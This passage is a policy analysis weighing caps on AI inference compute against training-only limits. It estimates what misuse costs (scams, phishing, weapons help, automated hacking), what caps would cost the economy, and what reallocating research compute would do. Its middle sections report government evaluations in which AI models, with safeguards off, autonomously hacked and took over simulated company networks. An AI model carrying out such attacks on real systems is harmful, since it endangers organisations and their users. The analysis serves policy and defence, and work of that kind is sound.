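Here p is the chance that the attempt works, g is the gain if it does, t is the number of tokens it takes, in millions, and c is the price per million tokens. Suppose a scam conversation takes 100,000 tokens and one target in 1,000 hands over $1,000. An attempt then brings in $1 on average, so the scam is profitable below $10 per million tokens. A phishing email might take 1,000 tokens. If one in 10,000 earns $500, the average is 5 cents, and the emails are profitable below $50 per million tokens. Someone with $20,000 to spend on 20 million tokens of advice for building a weapon could afford up to $1,000 per million.

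| Use | Tokens | Worth to the user | Cost at $1 per million | Cost at $100 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scam conversation | 100,000 | $1 | 10 cents | $10 |
| One phishing email | 1,000 | 5 cents | 0.1 cents | 10 cents |
| Advice on one weapon | 20 million | $20,000 | $20 | $2,000 |

These inputs are only illustrative. At $100 per million tokens, both frauds would lose money, while the advice would cost the weapon-builder a tenth of their budget. But that price would end some honest uses too. By the earlier estimates, employers would pay at most $30 per million tokens for an agent that does hard software tasks, so they would give up those agents before criminals gave up AI-written phishing. Criminals could also go back to sending everyone the same email, which takes almost no compute. If efficiency tripled each year, the gains would cancel a hundredfold price rise in a little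 over four years.

### Token budgets and success at hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much better AI does at hacking when it can use more tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analysed tests in which ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still solving more tasks as they approached that limit.

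According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

More tokens also let models do longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it. The best models could do hacking tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours when given 50 million.

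This pattern suggests that a price rise would reduce mass attacks far more than a determined attack on one target. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5 percentage points per doubling. Attackers who don't mind which organisations they break into could spread 5 billion tokens over 2,500 targets and expect 125 successes. If the price rose tenfold, they would expect 12 or 13 for the same money. Attackers with a single target and enough money for 50 million tokens at the old price would see their chance of success fall from 30% to about 12%, but they could restore it by paying ten times as much, or $100 instead of $10 at AISI's average cost.

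Taking over a whole network costs more, though still not much. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median cost was $429.

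AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was responding to alarms on the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Many real companies would be harder to attack. Still, a hundredfold rise in price would raise the cost of the cheaper run to only $16,800, which a government or a successful criminal gang could afford.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network, which suggests the newer models succeeded mainly because of how OpenAI trained them. A ban on training stronger models would therefore have done more to prevent such attacks than a cap on running them.

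### How much compute a large campaign would use

Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents for running models, and all of them run the example model from earlier sections. At 30% utilisation they would process about 1.3 quadrillion tokens a day. The table compares four very large campaigns with that total.

| Campaign | Assumed use | Tokens a day | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking attempts on 100,000 organisations in a month | 100 million tokens per organisation | 330 billion | 0.03% |
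| A billion phishing emails a day | 1,000 tokens per email | 1 trillion | 0.08% |
| Propaganda from 100,000 fake accounts | 10,000 tokens per account a day | 1 billion | 0.0001% |
| Surveillance of all that 100 million people say and write | 20,000 tokens per person a day | 2 trillion | 0.15% |

With the least favourable values for utilisation and model size, each share would be 18 times larger, but the surveillance would still take less than 3% of the total and the phishing less than 1.5%.

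The hacking figure is probably too high, because AISI's token counts include text that a model re-reads, and re-reading usually takes less computation than writing. Prices reflect this difference. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, compares an early estimate of $12,500 for a run of 100 million tokens with the figure of about $85 that AISI later reported for two Claude Opus models. The early estimate charged every token at the output price of a more expensive model.

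Even if a government cut the world's deployment compute to a tenth of the assumed total, enough would remain for any of these campaigns. A cap would therefore reduce misuse only by raising the price of compute, and the effect would depend on how much attackers could pay compared with other users.

Surveillance uses the most compute of the four, but a higher price is unlikely to stop it, because the customer is usually a state that could reserve compute for itself.

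### Attacks and influence campaigns in 2026

Attackers already use AI agents at scale. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers use software built for red teaming, in which security staff attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses. The software directs a language model through repeated attempts. In one case, an agent given only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a flaw at a healthcare organisation in Argentina within 90 minutes.

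The NCSC says none of the weaknesses are new, but agents search for them faster and more thoroughly than people do, at little cost. The rise is recent. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws AI was helping to uncover.

A higher price might reduce AI-assisted attacks that depend on trying many targets cheaply. But a cap might not reach the "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" that the NCSC names as sources of AI. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own or rented chips. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A run of 100 million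 tokens cost an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far through the test network. A hundredfold price rise would bring the DeepSeek run to $119.

People who run open models still need chips, so a cap on the whole chip stock would raise their costs. Capping only the large AI companies would push attackers towards open models. Either cap would be hard to apply to small clusters. MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, and these could process about 2 billion tokens a day with the example model, ignoring memory limits. That is enough for 20 hacking runs of 100 million tokens each, or 2 million phishing emails. Attackers who buy resold access would be even harder to price out, because the reseller may be using an account that somebody else pays for.

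The influence campaigns that OpenAI shut down in October 2026 used so little compute that its price hardly mattered. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian operation that set up a fake research centre in Latin America. Local employees, who apparently did not know who they worked for, produced much of its published material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that they seem to have used it mostly to write reports for their superiors.

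An Iranian network used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Even if ChatGPT wrote every article, at 10,000 tokens each and $100 per million tokens, the set would have cost about $100. OpenAI found that false stories placed in established media appeared to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. These campaigns seem to have been limited by access to credible outlets rather than by the supply of text.

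### Help with a single weapon

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that directly tested whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of the participants, 77 could use the leading models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters, and 76 had only the internet.

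Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, so the trial found no significant benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Participants in the AI group averaged 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over 39 sessions. At 10,000 tokens per prompt, a participant would use 9 million tokens, costing $9 at $1 per million and $900 at $100 per million. A serious weapons project would spend far more on equipment. Hong and colleagues also checked whether participants who used more tokens did better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for the comparison, and found no significant effect.

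So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit, and models have improved a lot since mid-2025. Better models would probably make each answer more useful without requiring anyone to buy more answers. AISI also found that extra compute helps little when feedback is weak, and laboratory experiments often take days to produce results.

A cap could still reduce this danger a little by discouraging some of the people who would try. If 1,000 people each had a one-in-1,000 chance of building a weapon, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. If a higher price deterred 100 of them, the chance would fall to 59%.

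The effect would be larger if the weapon required a long research project that AI agents carried out themselves. AISI estimates that agents doing software and hacking tasks need millions of tokens for work that would take a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. At a billion tokens a week, a year of such work would take about 50 billion tokens, which would cost $50,000 at $1 per million tokens and $5 million at $100 per million. The higher price would make the project too expensive for most small groups, though not for states.

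### Defenders need compute too

The main objection to using a uniform cap against misuse is that it would also raise costs for defenders, who use AI models to find flaws before attackers do, watch networks for break-ins and filter messages. When AISI set AI agents to attack a copy of its own systems, every model it used found something worth fixing, and the institute expects that larger token budgets could reveal more. A basic commercial alarm system did not flag any of the agents' activity as a security event, which suggests that some organisations will also need better monitoring.

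The work is already on a large scale. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a month. Futurescot describes the NCSC's plan for "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain attacks as they happen, so the blue agents would have to run all the time.

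Defenders often need more compute than attackers because they have to check everything. If one email in 100 is a phishing attempt, a filter that reads every email processes about 100 times as many tokens as the criminals' model writes. A company can use a much smaller model for filtering, but the cost would still rise in proportion to the price of compute. A company that used 100 million tokens to test each of 1,000 systems every month would pay $100,000 a month at $1 per million tokens and $10 million at $100. At the higher price, an attacker could test just one of those systems for $10,000.

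Defenders can reduce this disadvantage by sharing the work. When Linux developers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, whereas attackers have to break into each target separately. Defenders also have a few months before open models catch up with the best closed ones. During that time, they can search for flaws with closed models that attackers can use only under safeguards. Scarce compute would slow that search when it was most useful.

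If AI helps attackers more than defenders, the cap might reduce successful attacks for a while by making compute scarcer for both. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC also says that established good practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen, so careful organisations could still defend themselves with less compute. But the benefit would depend on attackers paying the higher price for compute, and those with open models or stolen accounts might avoid much of it.

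### Exempting defensive work

Advocates of a cap can reply that governments could exempt defensive uses. Testing a million organisations once a month, with 100 million tokens for each, would take about 0.3% of the 10 million H100-equivalents in the example, or less than 5% with the least favourable values. A government could reserve that much compute without giving up the cap.

It is difficult to decide who may use an agent that searches programs for flaws, because the agent does the same computation whether its user plans to fix the flaws or exploit them. The recent attacks in Britain used software written for defenders. The legal difference is whether the system's owner has agreed to the test, and inspectors cannot learn that by counting chips or tokens.

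Regulators could exempt organisations instead of tasks. Security firms, hospitals that test their own networks and developers of widely used software might qualify, and regulators could require each to prove that it controls the system it tests. That requirement would work for a company's own network but would help little with open-source code, which anyone may download and search for flaws without touching another person's computer.

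Exempt accounts would also be valuable to thieves. If the price under the cap were $100 per million tokens and exempt users paid $1, a reseller could make up to $99 on every million tokens. A cap with exemptions would give illegal resellers, who already supply attackers, a much larger profit margin. An attacker with a hospital's stolen login would then pay far less than a small business that needed the tokens to defend itself but did not know how to apply for an exemption.

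## What a serving limit costs compared with a training-only limit

Honest users buy nearly all the compute that serves AI models, so they would bear nearly all the cost of making it scarce. A training-only limit would spare them this cost at first and might make AI cheaper for a while. Nobody appears to have directly estimated how much more a serving limit would cost, but company accounts, a simple model of demand and some economic forecasts give a rough idea.

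### Why the costs differ

Under a training-only limit, a company that may no longer train a larger model can still use the chips it bought for training to serve customers. The cost comes later, when customers lack the better models that companies would otherwise have built. A serving limit has a cost as soon as it is tight enough to restrict use, because customers have to give up uses they were already paying for. Their losses increase with each year that demand would have grown.

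The number of chips that a training-only limit frees for inference depends on how the law defines training. OpenAI used about 40% of its compute for inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a ban freed the other 60%, OpenAI could serve 2.5 times as much. But final training runs, which produce the released models, use only a small part of research compute. Epoch AI puts them at 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. A ban that stopped only OpenAI's final runs would free about 6% of its compute, enough to serve 14% more. The actual increase would probably be larger, because a developer with no final run ahead has less reason to do the experiments that lead up to one.

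A training-only limit also saves more money. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025 and $7.5 billion on cost of revenue, which includes running its models for customers. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expects to spend nearly $440 billion on training by the end of the decade. A strict training ban would free much of that money for other uses.

### How much compute and money serving involves

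Estimates of serving's share of all AI compute run from just under half to two-thirds. *推理时代，中国算力的机会在哪里* (冀, 2026) cites a McKinsey forecast that the share will rise from 47% in 2025 to about 60% in 2030, while data-centre capacity for inference grows from 21 to 93 gigawatts. The research firm Futurum (2026) puts inference at about 59% of spending on AI platforms, up from 26% in 2022. *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026) reports the highest figure, two-thirds of AI workloads, from Positron AI, which sells inference servers and so has an interest in a high number.

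OpenAI may instead be shifting its compute spending away from serving. The research firm Sacra puts its inference costs at $8.4 billion in 2025 and a projected $14.1 billion in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. These figures imply that serving would fall from about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 to 28% in 2026. They come from different documents and may define inference differently, which could also explain why Epoch AI puts the 2025 share at only 40%. If the trend is real, a training-only limit would free a growing share of the leading developers' chips.

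A cap on serving could also affect much more than chatbots and agents. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs other kinds of models, such as the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. A cap on all inference would cover these models too, unless the law exempted them.

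Customers now pay OpenAI and Anthropic together more than $100 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of $40 billion in July 2026, according to Sacra. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), which covers the company's filing for a stock-market listing. It took in another $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

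Anthropic's revenue also exceeds its spending on compute. In the second quarter it earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar of compute and infrastructure expense. Sacra reports that the figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Both ratios understate revenue per dollar spent on serving customers, because the expense also includes compute used for other purposes.

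### What people lose when use is capped

Suppose customers spend S a year on AI services and pay exactly what the services cost to provide. Suppose also that demand is unit-elastic, meaning that when the price falls by 1%, people use about 1% more, and total spending stays at S. If people would use m times as much without the cap as with it, then each year

net loss = S × [ln m − (1 − 1/m)]

The first term, ln m, is the value of the services that people go without. The second, 1 − 1/m, is the avoided cost of chips, electricity and other resources.

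If a cap halves use, m is 2. People lose services worth 0.69 S and the economy saves resources worth 0.5 S, for a net loss of 0.19 S. The loss is fairly small because the cap removes the least valuable uses, which were worth only a little more than they cost.

Customers lose much more than the economy as a whole does. Halving the supply doubles the price, so customers still spend S but get half as much. That leaves them 0.69 S worse off, while whoever owns the remaining capacity, or sells the permits to use it, gains 0.5 S.

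The loss is much larger when the cap prevents growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and three more such years would multiply it by 27. Suppose the price of AI services fell to 1/27 of its present level over that time, which would raise use 27-fold, but a cap held use at today's level. Nobody would give up a service they already had, but people would forgo additional services worth 3.3 S a year, while saving resources worth 0.96 S. The net loss of about 2.3 S is 12 times the loss from halving use today.

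Even this figure may be too low, because it assumes that total spending stays at S while use grows. The largest cloud companies are increasing their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI. If spending on AI services grew at that rate for three years, it would reach 4.9 S, and the same cap would cost about 11.5 S a year.

If S is $100 billion, roughly what customers now pay OpenAI and Anthropic, halving use would cost $19 billion a year. Freezing use for three years would cost about $230 billion in the third year if spending stayed flat, and about $1.1 trillion if spending grew by 70% a year.

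More efficient software would not reduce these losses. It would let people get more from the capped compute, but they would also have got more from the compute the cap denies them, so m stays the same. Under a fixed cap, people could be much better off than they are today and still far worse off than they would be without it.

A cap looser than the supply of chips costs nothing, and Plan A's cap would be that loose at recent growth rates. A cap that held growth below its current rate would affect prices at once, because compute is already scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, though this figure is highly uncertain, and that the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. By May 2026, hourly chip rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

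### How the loss depends on demand

Demand may not be unit-elastic. In the table, an elasticity of 0.5 means use responds to price about half as strongly as in the main example, and an elasticity of 2 means it responds twice as strongly. S is today's annual spending.

| Elasticity | Net loss if a cap halves today's use | Net loss if a cap prevents 27-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 S | 0.9 S |
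| 1 | 0.19 S | 2.3 S |
| 2 | 0.09 S | 3.4 S |

When demand is inelastic, people badly need the services they already use and have few uses for more, so cuts hurt most. When demand is elastic, they can easily give up some current uses but would find many new ones if the price fell, so a freeze hurts most. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price would have to fall to 1/729 of its present level for use to grow 27-fold. With an elasticity of 2, it would have to fall only to about a fifth.

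Chinese data suggest that demand is fairly elastic. 冀 reports that China's daily use rose from about 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, a 1,400-fold increase. Epoch AI found that prices for models of equal ability fell 13-fold a year on average. If Chinese prices fell at that rate, they would have fallen about 170-fold over two years, and use would have grown eight times as much as prices fell.

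But some of that growth came from better models, which people would have used more even at the old prices, and some came from longer tasks. By Anthropic's figures, which 冀 cites, an agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a group of agents about 15 times as many. Token use therefore grew faster than the number of tasks, and the Chinese figures are not enough to determine the elasticity.

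### What the example omits

The resource savings would mostly come after the first few years. Companies have already bought many of their chips, so a cap imposed today would at first save the economy little more than electricity. Tully reports that Anthropic has signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion and cannot cancel 70% of them by value. If a cap halved its serving, Anthropic would still have to pay for much of the idle capacity. The net loss from halving use would then be closer to 0.69 S than to 0.19 S, unless the chips could be used for something else. Research is the obvious alternative, but a training limit would restrict that as well.

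The example also assumes that the price rises until only the most valuable uses remain. In practice, companies often ration in other ways. During the shortage of early 2026, Anthropic told subscribers that they would reach their usage limits faster at peak hours, and OpenAI began closing its video generator Sora as demand for its coding assistant surged, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Limits like these apply to urgent questions from a hospital as much as to trivial ones.

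With an elasticity of 2, a cap that removed half of all uses at random would cost 0.5 S, nearly six times as much as one that removed the least valuable half.

A serving limit would also leave companies fewer ways to cope than they had in that shortage. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists cutting research and training smaller models among companies' options when they run short of chips. Both free up compute for serving customers, but cutting research would not help if the law capped serving itself.

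Profit margins raise the cost further. If customers pay twice what it costs to serve them, even the least valuable uses are worth about twice their cost. Halving use then eliminates services worth 69% of customers' spending and saves resources worth only 25% of it, so the net loss rises from 19% to 44% of spending.

A training-only limit has the opposite effect in its first years. Customers would gain services worth 0.92 S a year if the limit let companies serve 2.5 times as much with chips they already owned, or about 0.13 S if it freed only enough chips to serve 14% more. These gains would not last if companies then bought fewer chips, and the value lost from models that were never trained could eventually be many times larger.

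The demand example cannot be used to estimate the economic loss from those missing models. It also leaves out any harm that either limit prevents, which has to be weighed separately against the cost.

### An investor's model of a two-year pause

In May 2026 an investor published a model of how a pause in AI development would affect share prices, partly to predict how strongly people would oppose one. In the model, an international agency imposes drastic limits for two years from the start of 2028, which cut spending on training by 90% and slow AI progress to a fifth of its former speed. Companies can still run their models, and inference becomes cheaper because chips previously used for training are available for it.

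In the median result, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 27.8% immediately and is still 17.6% lower after a year. The companies that develop the leading models lose 69% of their value at first, and chipmakers lose 56%. Companies outside AI lose 12% but recover almost all of it within a year.

The index falls by 22.2% if most of AI's near-term value comes from using and refining existing models, and by 31.2% if that value requires fundamentally new abilities, and so new training runs.

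This range shows why the model's cost estimate applies to a training-type limit. Investors lose the profits they expected from better models, and their losses rise with how much those profits depend on training. Existing services continue, and the industry's revenue grows by 33% in 2029, the second year of the pause. A serving limit would restrict that growth too, even if AI's value did not depend on new training.

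The model has serious weaknesses. It outputs an implied loss of $839 trillion in the market value of AI companies, although the whole index is worth only $72 trillion before the pause. That loss is 7.5 times the model's $112 trillion present value of lost AI revenue, so the model may have multiplied many years' revenue by a ratio meant for a single year's, which would count future revenue repeatedly. The 27.8% fall comes from the losses listed by sector, which are far smaller, at about $16 trillion for AI companies and $20 trillion in all. The error, if it is one, may not affect the headline result, but it is a reason to distrust the calculation.

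The length of the pause also makes little difference to the index, which falls by 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year one. This is probably because nearly all the lost revenue comes after the pause. AI companies earn about $1.8 trillion less during the two years of the pause, but about $540 trillion less over the whole period to 2040, before discounting. They restart from a smaller base, and the model assumes that regulation then holds progress to half its unrestricted rate. The headline figure therefore depends mostly on beliefs about the 2030s, and the investor describes some of the assumptions as fairly arbitrary.

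A reader objected that the model seems to equate the stock market with the economy. Investors who sell AI shares put the money into something else, and over time companies and workers also move to other activities. The lasting cost to the economy depends on how much less it can produce, which share prices measure poorly.

The objection would matter even more for a serving limit. In the demand example, halving use costs customers 0.69 S, but the owners of the remaining capacity gain 0.5 S. Share prices would reflect the owners' gain but little of the customers' loss. A serving limit could therefore raise the value of a company that already owns many chips while making the country poorer.

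The model's revenue figures still allow a rough estimate of the extra cost of a serving limit. Suppose governments paused training and also froze serving at its 2028 level. With the pause alone, AI revenue would be $1.22 trillion in 2029. If compute would otherwise have grown by about 60% that year, as the model assumes, the demand formula gives an extra loss of about $120 billion. By 2032, without the freeze, compute would have grown about sixfold and revenue would be $3.1 trillion, so the extra loss would be about $3 trillion a year. This estimate has the weaknesses of both models, but it illustrates how quickly the cost of a fixed cap can grow.

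### How much output is at stake

Forecasts of AI's total effect on the economy give a rough ceiling for such estimates. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), by economists working with the Anthropic Institute, calculates that GDP in 2030 would be 1.6% larger than in an economy without AI in its modest scenario, 8.3% larger in the substantial one and 32% larger in the extreme one. The paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, but median expectations in a survey of 10,980 American adults were close to the substantial scenario.

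At today's US GDP of about $33 trillion, these gains would be worth roughly $0.5 trillion, $2.7 trillion and $11 trillion a year. Adding a serving limit to a training ban could remove only the gains that existing models would have delivered under the ban alone. If those were half of the gain in the substantial scenario, the extra cost would be at most about 4% of GDP, or $1.4 trillion a year. A cap that left some services running would cost less.

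In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The models available when training stopped might be unable to do that, no matter how many copies companies ran. If so, the training ban alone would cause most of the loss. The total loss would be much larger, and adding a serving limit would account for a smaller share of it.

The scenarios cannot narrow the range further because Korinek and colleagues treat all capital as a single good, so their model cannot show how much output would fall if only compute were scarce. Their separate assumptions about how many tasks AI can affect and how widely people use it come closer to the distinction between the two limits, since a training ban would mainly restrict the number of tasks and a serving limit would mainly restrict use.

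The cost could exceed even the ceiling, because GDP leaves out most of the value people get from using AI at home, and the scenarios exclude rapid progress in robotics and stop at 2030.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, distinguishes training compute from inference compute. Together, the two determine what share of tasks AI can do and how much AI labour is available for each task. Someone could in principle use such a model to compare a cap on training compute with a cap on inference compute.

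*GATE*'s headline results, however, are far above most forecasts. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists *GATE*'s default prediction as 30% annual growth in world output by 2035, with investment in compute exceeding 10% of world GDP. The world economy is a little over $100 trillion, so one year of such growth would add more than $30 trillion, compared with about $3 trillion at the recent rate. Ege Erdil, *GATE*'s lead author, does not personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

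One reason for the high figures is that in *GATE* a benevolent planner, rather than a market, chooses how much to invest. The planner's best choice for 2025 was about $25 trillion, while actual spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

At the other end of Cunningham's list, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.71% over ten years. If Acemoglu is right, even a severe serving limit would cost little, though it would also have much less automation to slow. If growth comes near *GATE*'s prediction, a fixed cap could cost trillions of dollars a year. In Restrepo's model, output eventually rises in proportion to compute, so the loss would keep growing as the cap kept more chips out of use.

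## Whether cheaper measures reduce the same risks

If a serving limit could cost trillions of dollars a year, it should achieve something that cheaper measures cannot. Larsen and Dean propose the strongest alternative, which would move chips toward serving rather than away from it. They would leave serving uncapped, restrict the compute that companies spend on capabilities research, and let customers use most of the compute this frees.

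### Moving chips from research to customers

In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises customer serving from 19% to 51%. Safety research and monitoring for misuse each grow from 4% to 11%. These shares are illustrative and not taken from an actual company, but they are plausible. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, according to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that figure covers more than capabilities research.

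The proposal depends on audited disclosures. As Larsen and Dean describe them, a company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what type of chip and for how many hours. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs. Work that makes AI more capable would count as capabilities research even if it also improved safety. Customer conversations that the company trains on would count too. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the figures.

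Larsen and Dean concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method by doing research on chips outside the log or labeling research as something else. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company reporting 15% might actually be using 21%.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likewise finds limits of this kind easy to agree on but fairly easy to game. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) suggests subtracting a company's serving compute from its total as a rough check. The paper also proposes capping individual training runs, because a huge run would be harder to disguise as something else.

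An earlier version set minimum shares instead of a maximum. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish in full, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Raising the customer share to 100% would amount to a temporary pause.

### How a 15% cap might buy a year

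Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Larsen's earlier rule of thumb, that a tenfold cut in research compute slows progress sixfold, gives a similar figure:

slowdown = 6^(log10(old share / new share))

Going from 64% to 15% slows progress by a factor of about 3.1. If the explosion would otherwise have taken six months, it would take nearly 19, a delay of just over a year. Larsen's 80% range for the sixfold figure gives delays of 7 to 16 months. The six months is an assumption, and the delay is proportional to it.

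Other models give research compute less weight. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses one in which software progress scales with research compute to the power of 0.45. With that exponent, the same cut slows progress by a factor of only 1.9, and the delay falls to between five and six months. The formula covers only software, so it leaves out the effect of smaller training runs. Tadepalli still concludes that the evidence favours restricting research compute. The evaluator METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, and Tadepalli's adjustment for growth in research compute reduces that share to less than half.

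A cap on the share of compute used for research also loosens as the company buys more chips. If its stock grew fourfold in a year, 15% of the new stock would equal 60% of the old one, almost as much as the example company devoted to research before the cap. The company would still be well behind where it would otherwise have been, but its research would be speeding up again. Larsen and Dean expect that a year's delay would most likely not prevent an AI takeover. They would use the time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

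### How a serving cap could speed up research

Capping only customer serving is also risky because a company will look for somewhere else to move the chips it can no longer use for customers, and research is the obvious choice. Gan notes that Anthropic, in a filing, calls its compute "a single, fungible pool". In the same filing, however, Anthropic warns that some of its infrastructure might not suit a change in needs.

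Suppose a law halved the compute used to serve customers, and the company in the example moved the freed chips to capabilities research. If the company started with 19% of its compute serving customers, research would rise from 64% to 73.5% of its compute, and by Larsen's rule progress would speed up by about 11%. If it started with 51% serving customers and no cap on research, research would rise from 19% to 44.5%, and the speed of progress would nearly double. The danger that such a law speeds up progress is therefore greatest for companies that use most of their compute to serve customers.

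Lost revenue might not prevent this. In the unit-elastic example from the previous section, customers spend as much on half the service as they once spent on all of it, so companies would keep their income and have spare chips. If customers spent less, companies could buy fewer chips and research would eventually slow, but they could move the chips they already owned to research at once.

A cap that also covered models running inside the company would partly close this gap, because automated researchers use inference. Companies could still run experiments and train models unless another rule restricted them. Even under a strict training ban, a serving limit would leave companies with idle chips, so they would have more to gain from cheating.

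Taking compute from customers can reduce risk if the law redirects it to safety research. Gan models a company that starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top experts, and Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts that chance to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of their services during those months. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

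These probabilities come from a scenario built on judgements about risk, and the ranking depends on how much research the company does. In the model, slowing research hurts customers by delaying both better AI models and the point when research no longer needs its chips. A given cut to research causes less delay when research takes up most of the compute. Gan finds that capabilities research is the cheaper source of chips for safety when the research share is above about 64%. The accounts showing at least 73% outside customer serving suggest that one leading developer is past that point. Neither result supports a serving limit that leaves companies free to choose how to use the chips.

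### What reallocation leaves in place

Reallocation is meant to slow AI research, and does little about most of the other risks that advocates want a serving limit to reduce. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company would have 2.7 times as much compute for customers, so it could run 2.7 times as many copies of a given model for them. Existing models would therefore spread through workplaces faster. Models able to do new kinds of work would arrive later, which would give some professions more time but would not help people whose jobs today's AI can already do.

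The same applies to human influence. Institutions would have an extra year before the most capable systems arrived, but cheaper AI would give them more reason to replace people in the meantime.

Misusers would also get cheaper compute. As customer serving grows in the example, monitoring stays at about a fifth of its size, so each conversation would get about the same scrutiny as before. The delay would help more. Newer models were much better at hacking in AISI's tests, so holding back stronger ones for a year would give defenders time that a modest price rise would not.

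The chip stock would keep growing, so the compute overhang that Forethought warns about would remain.

The costs also differ greatly. By the demand formula in the previous section, 2.7 times as much serving would be worth about as much to customers each year as their current annual spending on AI, provided the company already owned the chips. Customers would lose out later, when new models arrived a year late, whereas a serving limit takes services away from the start.

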